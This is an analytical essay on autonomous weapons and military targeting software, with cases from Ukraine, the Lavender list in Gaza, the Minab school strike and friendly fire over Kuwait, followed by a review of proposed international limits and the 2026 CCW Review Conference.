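Radio jamming was the main reason for automating the end of drone attacks in Ukraine. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video. The signal is often weakest near the target, because defenders place jammers there and a drone diving towards the ground can lose its line of sight to the pilot. The video therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when aim matters most. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets.

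Both sides found two ways to deal with jamming. One was to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it, which no jammer can block. Russia began using such drones in large numbers in 2024. The other was software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has marked, as the Bumblebee does. The cable leaves a person in control until impact, but it adds weight and can snag or break. Since the armies bought both kinds, they probably wanted mainly to keep hitting targets despite jamming, which did not require letting a machine choose the target.

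Kateryna Bondar, who studied Ukraine's military AI for the research institute CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, an army would need an average of 6.7 drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it, or 80 per cent fewer.

The true gain may be smaller. Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies that 20 to 40 per cent of ordinary drones reached their targets, so a rate of 75 per cent would be roughly two to four times higher. Guidance software also helps only once the drone is near its target. Suppose 80 per cent of drones reach the right area and their pilots find a target on 80 per cent of those flights. Even if the software never missed after locking on, only 64 per cent of all flights could end in a hit. The figure of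 70 to 80 per cent may therefore describe units working in good conditions, or only drones that got close enough to lock on. Nobody has published a trial in which the same pilots flew the same missions with and without the software.

There is even less evidence about friendly fire. Neither army has published a rate of attacks on its own troops, with or without automated guidance.

### Who selects targets in Ukraine

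In most attacks that outsiders can reconstruct, a person marked the target and software only steered the drone to it, which makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon. Claims that drones have selected targets without a person come mainly from manufacturers and from each side's accounts of the other.

The makers of the Ukrainian drone Saker Scout told New Scientist in October 2023 that it could recognize 64 types of Russian military equipment and had, on a small scale, attacked targets without human involvement. They released no records to verify this. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured drones and found a powerful commercial computer from the American company Nvidia. Such a computer makes autonomous target selection possible, but it can equally well run navigation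 software.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that drones, typically in groups of three, had coordinated attacks using software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. People set the target area, and the drones worked out the timing among themselves. The company said Ukrainian forces had used its software more than 100 times. As Transformer reported, people still take part at some point in each attack, but that can mean choosing one vehicle or a whole area.

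Commanders near the front have a practical reason to choose which vehicle a drone attacks. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers, so recognizing a T-72 does not establish which side it belongs to. If a drone searched for tanks by itself on a front that had moved since the morning, it could easily find one from its own side. This supports the argument that armies restrain weapons that endanger their own troops. But that reason for restraint offers little protection to people far behind the enemy's lines, where there are no friendly tanks to hit.

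Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 combined human target selection with automated flight. Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them near the bases. It said that pilots flew the drones and that software took over along a planned route when the signal failed. The targets were large aircraft parked on military airfields, which are among the easiest targets for such software. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. No source has reported that a drone chose a civilian target after losing its signal.

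### How Ukraine approves new drones

Ukraine's defence ministry must register a new system, a step called codification, before the armed forces can buy it through the normal channels. The government simplified this step for drones after the full-scale invasion, and it can now take just weeks. Brave1, a state agency, gives grants to developers, arranges tests and connects companies with frontline units. Since 2025 it has also invited foreign companies to send prototypes for trial in the war.

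Codification mainly checks whether a system works, is safe for its users and can be supplied. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it also has to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. It has not published these reviews, and it does not appear to require an extra approval for autonomy, as the United States does with its senior review. A software update that lets a drone search for targets might reach a unit without any official outside the programme looking at it.

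Units then decide which drones to keep using. Under a scheme that began in 2024, they earn points for hits they confirm on video and can exchange the points for equipment in an online market. Units earn few points with an unreliable drone, so its maker soon loses customers. But counting confirmed hits can hide attacks on the wrong target, as can Project Agincourt's plan to test weapons in combat.

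The best-documented drone attacks on civilians in the war in Ukraine have little to do with autonomy. In May 2025, the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in Kherson province, where their drones had killed almost 150 civilians since July 2024. The operators had watched their victims on video. Human control up to the moment of impact therefore protects civilians only if the operator wants to spare them.

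### The Lavender list in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers anonymously described a decision-support system called Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call and shared them with The Guardian. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to rate nearly every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. People with high enough ratings went on a list of possible targets, which peaked at about 37,000 names early in the war that began in October 2023. By their accounts, other software alerted officers when a listed person entered his home, and the air force then bombed the house, often at night with his family inside.

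The officers said the army allowed them to adopt the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. From then on, one officer said, he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. That number is uncertain because the sample was small. If staff had checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate also depends on where officers set the threshold, which the officers said had varied. A lower threshold makes the list longer and usually adds names supported by weaker evidence.

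The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful under international law and Israeli rules. The Guardian later reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described using machine learning to find members of Hamas and said that people made the decisions.

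The two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds on it. But they disagree about whether the army permitted this, and the evidence that could settle it, such as written orders and records of who approved each name and when, remains secret. The review time, the error rate and the length of the list are claims by several people with direct knowledge, and no court or independent investigator has confirmed them.

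The officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one low-ranking militant. The military denied this as well. If the officers are right, many of the civilian deaths would have resulted from a limit that commanders set, even where Lavender identified the militant correctly.

### Why a person's approval can be a weak check

Suppose Lavender lists 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and three of those ten are women. An officer who checks only that each target is a man removes the three women and approves the other 97. Seven of the 97 are still wrongly listed, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 7. The officers said the software tended to confuse militants with police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name. Most of these people are men, so the check would miss most of these errors.

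More time would help only if the officer also had independent evidence, such as a recent photograph of the house or a source who knows the man. An officer who spends ten minutes reading the data that produced the rating will probably agree with the rating, because it summarizes that data. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people may follow a machine's advice even when independent evidence is on the screen.

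An officer also needs to be able to refuse. If superiors expect dozens of approvals a day, the officer has to explain each refusal but can approve with one click, and a mistaken approval may never be discovered. The officer then still makes the decision legally, but has little influence over who is targeted.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The news outlet Drop Site reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

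No autonomous weapon was involved. A Tomahawk of this kind flies to a place people have chosen in advance, so it did not select the school. The automation came earlier, in Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff assemble and coordinate targets.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so public knowledge of its findings comes mainly from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to reporters. They described an accumulation of small failures. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as part of the compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.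 One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

The wrong entry then went into Maven along with many others, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours in earlier wars to several minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also review targets, so the software did not act alone, but none of them stopped the strike on the school.

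The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in it, and that there was no evidence that its software had been at fault. In the findings reported so far, investigators blame outdated intelligence, haste and over-reliance by staff, and have not identified a malfunction in Maven. Better software might still have saved the school. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

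Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut another safeguard, the units that work to prevent civilian harm, by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these units reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left them out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. If checking a target takes half an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in 50 hours each, while one person would need more than 12 ordinary working weeks. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised the alarm, but a reviewer whose job is to map civilian buildings would have had a reason to look for a playground.

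UN investigators were harsher in September. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and commercial images had shown the playground for eight years.

Public acknowledgement has been slow. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, reported within a week that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, and WBOI's broadcast confirms that a preliminary inquiry reached that conclusion. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans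 to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said top officials wanted to withhold the main report until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, though officials involved had called it all but complete for months. No release of the report had come to light by early December.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. That requirement would do little if the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by leaving the investigation open.

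### Three fighters over Kuwait

On the night of 1 March, American time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Central Command's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake. All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service lists four F-15Es lost in the war, so friendly fire destroyed three and the enemy destroyed one.

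The Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with early accounts, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The phrase "air defenses" can refer to fighters as well as Patriot batteries. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* described a Kuwaiti Patriot battery as the generally accepted culprit and compared the incident with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

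The physical evidence fits that report better. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) notes that one of the jets came down with its tail fins missing and its engines burning, and that everyone aboard all three got out. Both details suggest small missiles fired from behind rather than the heavier missiles of a ground battery, which usually do more damage. TWZ could not confirm the report, and Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, called it uncorroborated. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that experts who examined later images also thought an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, but that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

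On this evidence, a pilot probably fired the missiles, and automated air defences may have had no part in the losses. Shared equipment could still have contributed, since a faulty identification system or a wrong track on a data link could have misled a pilot as easily as a battery crew. Until the investigators publish their findings, the case should not count as a failure of autonomy or as proof that people identify aircraft more reliably than automated systems do.

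### Where the harm came from

For each case, the table separates what the software did from what people did. The entries for Gaza follow the officers' account, which the Israeli military disputes.

| Case | What software did | What people did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, Kargu-2 | Possibly selected and struck targets | Unknown | No documented mistaken attack |
| Ukraine and Russia | Mostly guided drones to marked targets | Mostly selected the targets | No published error rate for autonomous selection |
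| Gaza, Lavender | Rated people and listed them | Approved names in about 20 seconds | About one name in ten was wrong |
| Iran, Minab school | Combined data and helped to build target lists | Approved the target | An outdated record passed every check |
| Kuwait, three F-15Es | Unknown | A pilot probably fired | Misidentification, cause unpublished |

In the cases with the most evidence of harm to civilians, people approved targets that were based on bad data or that they had hardly examined. Neither Lavender nor Maven selects targets in the sense that the Harpy does. Directive 3000.09 would not require senior review of either unless officials treated the software as part of an autonomous weapon. The Tomahawk is exempt because it strikes only targets that people have chosen. The American procedure is therefore strictest about a kind of weapon that has caused little documented harm so far,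 and it does not cover the software used to help prepare the target list at Minab.

Armies have rarely used autonomous selection, so the amount of harm it has caused does not show that it is the safer method. If people approve 100,000 attacks and get 1 per cent wrong, they make 1,000 mistakes. If autonomous weapons carry out 100 attacks and 10 per cent are mistakes, the total is only ten, although each attack is ten times as likely to be a mistake. Nobody outside the armed forces knows the real numbers for either method.

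Automation also makes bad data more harmful and approval quicker. An old error in a database does less damage when staff can prepare only 20 targets a day, because most of the wrong entries never reach a commander. Software that prepares 1,000 targets brings many more of those errors forward and leaves less time to review each target. Warnings about speed usually concern exchanges between machines. At Minab, and in Gaza if the officers are right, the harm came from speed within a single military, whose commanders could have slowed the work down without asking an opponent to do the same.

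None of these wars has produced a confirmed case of autonomous weapons running out of control, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. If one serious failure in ten becomes public, the chance that 28 failures would all stay secret is 0.9²⁸, or about 5 per cent. The absence of confirmed cases would then rule out only totals above 28 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If one failure in a hundred becomes public, it would be compatible with almost 300 failures.

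The real share may well be low. As with the hypothetical Magpie, a unit may never learn that a munition without a radio link hit the wrong target. Survivors cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose to attack them, and the army that knows has reasons not to disclose it. At Minab, the missiles killed more than 150 people in a building that anyone could find on a satellite image. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials, but nine months later the government had still not said so publicly.

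## What limits between states could add

Two states can each approve their weapons carefully and still field systems that provoke each other. Neither country's reviewers can examine the other's software, so only an arrangement between the two states can address how the systems interact. Governments have given this problem little attention. Klare (2023) points out in *Assessing the Dangers* that a US commission on AI warned of "unintended conflict escalation" in 2021, yet devoted four of its report's 756 pages to ways to reduce the danger.

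### Rules for encounters

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some crews steered across the other side's bows or pointed guns at it. In May 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which dealt only with conduct, not with the size or armament of either navy. Captains may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. Each navy gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and officers from both sides meet every year to discuss incidents.

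Horowitz and Scharre, who emphasise different dangers in autonomous weapons, jointly proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might, for example, require armed drones to stay 50 kilometres from the other side's ships and forbid either side from pointing fire-control radars at the other. Such rules would prevent some exchanges by removing ambiguous approaches that software could classify as attacks. They would also give people more time, since a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 50 kilometres but only two minutes to cover five.

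Compliance is fairly easy to check because the rules concern observable behaviour. A ship's radar measures how close a drone comes, and a warning receiver detects a fire-control radar. If one side breaks a rule, the other can bring its recordings to the annual meeting without either side revealing its software.

The 1972 agreement did not settle disputes about whose waters a ship was in. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed. Uncrewed craft add a dispute over how much protection they deserve. In December 2016 a Chinese crew took a US Navy underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and kept it for five days. Rules of this kind also work best in peacetime, because two states that are fighting each other will not keep their drones 50 kilometres away.

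### Hotlines and the US-China channel

A hotline is useful after an attack, while the victim's government is deciding what the attack meant. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, because messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Indian and Pakistani officers used a military hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

A warning sent in time can be much more convincing than a later apology. Suppose a Magpie, the hypothetical radar-hunting munition, strays, and the Army tells the other government where it is so that air defences can shoot it down. Before the warning, the other government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. It expects such a warning in half of accidents but in only 2 per cent of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, the warning lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. But the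 Magpie has no radio link, so the Army would seldom know in time to send the warning.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for alerts about AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use it to tell each other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he meant incidents involving either side's AI models. A stray munition might not qualify, especially one like the Magpie, which may contain no such model. The same article adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

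Each side can test a hotline and time the other's responses, but it cannot force the other to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline also cannot show that a message is true, and is far too slow to stop an exchange between machines that lasts only seconds.

### Pledges of human control

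In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. If states keep these pledges, an automated exchange cannot become a nuclear war unless a person orders a nuclear strike. Many officers seem to want this limit anyway. In 2019, when Klare asked Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, about AI in nuclear command, Shanahan called it the "one area where I pause".

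No outsider can inspect a nuclear command system, so the pledges are credible mainly because leaders do not want to give up the decision. The pledges also do not cover the software leaders use to learn what is happening. Klare explains that the major powers use the same early-warning and communications links for nuclear and conventional forces, so a leader could mistake a conventional strike on these links for the start of a nuclear attack. A promise not to attack the shared links would address this danger more directly, and the victim would probably notice a violation.

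Trump and Xi may have extended the principle to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text. Even under Bessent's wording, a skirmish between two drone patrols might not count as a major operation.

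The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day. All three spoke about peace or nuclear risk, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) mentions no joint commitment on AI in nuclear command.

### Pausing automated fire

A state can cap its weapons' responses on its own, but it may fear that an enemy will exploit the cap. An agreement could reduce that fear by making both sides pause. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, propose a treaty that would require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. The breaker would trip when an "escalation metric" rose too quickly, then pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could still see what the enemy was doing.

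They suggest basing the metric on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. These measures may change too slowly to stop a flash war, since a front rarely widens within 30 seconds. For automated exchanges, the number of shots fired would be a better trigger.

Each side would have to rely on its own count of shots, because war has no equivalent of a stock exchange's official price. But when fire escalates quickly, even a large undercount delays a pause only slightly. Suppose fighting begins with one shot and grows by 32 per cent each two-second round, and both sides have agreed to pause at ten shots a round. A side with perfect sensors pauses after nine rounds, or 18 seconds. A side whose sensors miss a third of the shots pauses one round later.

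The objection that an attacker could exploit the pause is harder to answer. An attacker could stay just below the threshold, or trip the breaker on purpose and advance with crewed forces while the other side's weapons were idle. Brown, Gould and Hamilton reply that the metric could include subtler forms of aggression and that defenders could still respond in proportion. They also accept that defenders might suffer short-term defeats, which they consider better than a wider war.

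Whether a commander would accept that bargain depends on what could be lost during a pause. Suppose that pausing during a real attack does 5 units of harm, and that failing to pause during a false alarm has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that does 100 units. If *q* is the chance that the attack is real, pausing is better when 5*q* is less than 10(1 − *q*), so *q* must be below two-thirds. If pausing could mean losing an aircraft carrier, counted as 40 units, *q* must be below 20 per cent. States are therefore more likely to agree on a pause for loitering munitions near a border than for the guns that protect a ship. Exempting purely defensive weapons such as the Phalanx would add little danger.

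The other side can see whether the firing stops, but only once a crisis has begun. Before that, a state could demonstrate its circuit breaker on a test range, but it could switch the breaker off the next day.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on targeting people would go further than the American directive, which allows such weapons after senior review. It would protect civilians and surrendering soldiers from weapons whose sensors cannot recognize them as such, but it would not stop an exchange between Magpies and air-defence radars.

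The other ban might stop such an exchange, depending on what "unpredictable" means. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ban could permit the Magpie if users had to foresee only how it behaves against ordinary radars. If they also had to foresee how it would interact with an unknown automated defence, the ban would prohibit most weapons that respond to an enemy.

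Compliance would be hard to check. A thermal camera can find both trucks and soldiers, so inspectors could not tell from the hardware what a drone was meant to attack. The 1997 landmine treaty is easier to verify, since a state can destroy its mines in front of witnesses. Even so, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure.

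### The Review Conference of November 2026

The ICRC and many governments hoped to begin negotiating such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution asking the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted for it, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and nine abstained. Voting for "an instrument" did not necessarily mean supporting a treaty. Midway through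 the Review Conference, which had fewer participants, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how delegates weakened the text. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

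| Stage | Wording of the mandate |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol" |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

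The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a mandate to "begin drafting" and a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the experts would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A binding protocol is still possible, but any party can veto it.

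Russia led the opposition, blocking the agenda on the first day and reportedly objecting to the word "negotiate". Delegates heard that Moscow had not authorized its team to accept any negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. Both countries had previously said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The Guardian also counted South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding rules. But it listed European and NATO states in general, along with China, as supporting a protocol or open to one, so the positions of some of these allies are unclear.

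The United States also suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can conclude treaties in 15 months. In September, American and Russian delegates had removed from the experts' draft a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The United States therefore seems willing to endorse human involvement in a general understanding with China, but not in a detailed text that might become law.

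States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. This would avoid the veto, and the treaty might make autonomous weapons harder for other states to justify. But a treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the militaries whose autonomous systems are most likely to encounter an opponent's.

### Can anyone check software?

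Inspectors can count missiles and test for chemicals, but a limit on software is much harder to verify. A drone that attacks only marked vehicles may differ by a single setting from one that chooses its own targets. A state could show inspectors the restricted version and install the other after they leave. It would also hesitate to reveal code that an enemy could use to fool its weapons.

Some useful limits avoid the problem because they concern distance, numbers or whether firing stops. For others, sealed records could help. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a record of each attack and protect it with a cryptographic hash. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A state would deposit the code soon after an attack and keep the record secret. In a dispute, the state could open the record, and investigators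 could recalculate the code to check that nobody had changed the record since the deposit.

The code would not prove that the original record was accurate, so a determined state could still cheat. But inadvertent escalation often involves a state that is telling the truth and needs to be believed. Partial evidence may also reassure some rivals enough that they keep their own checks.

### Is existing law enough?

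Some delegations in Geneva argued that international humanitarian law is already enough. It governs attacks with autonomous weapons and requires states party to Additional Protocol I to review new ones. Additional rules would not necessarily improve compliance. UN investigators concluded that the American strike on the school at Minab had violated the existing duty to verify a target.

More than 100 states have said that autonomous weapons raise new problems. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, when or where. It is then hard to say how that person could have weighed the harm to civilians beforehand. A treaty could settle this by limiting where such weapons operate, for how long, and against what types of target.

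The argument that existing law is enough is weakest on escalation. Humanitarian law governs how armed forces attack, but it does not set a minimum distance between two automated patrols or a point at which both must stop firing. International rules against collisions applied to American and Soviet warships in 1967, but the two governments still needed a separate agreement to stop their crews from staging mock attacks on each other.
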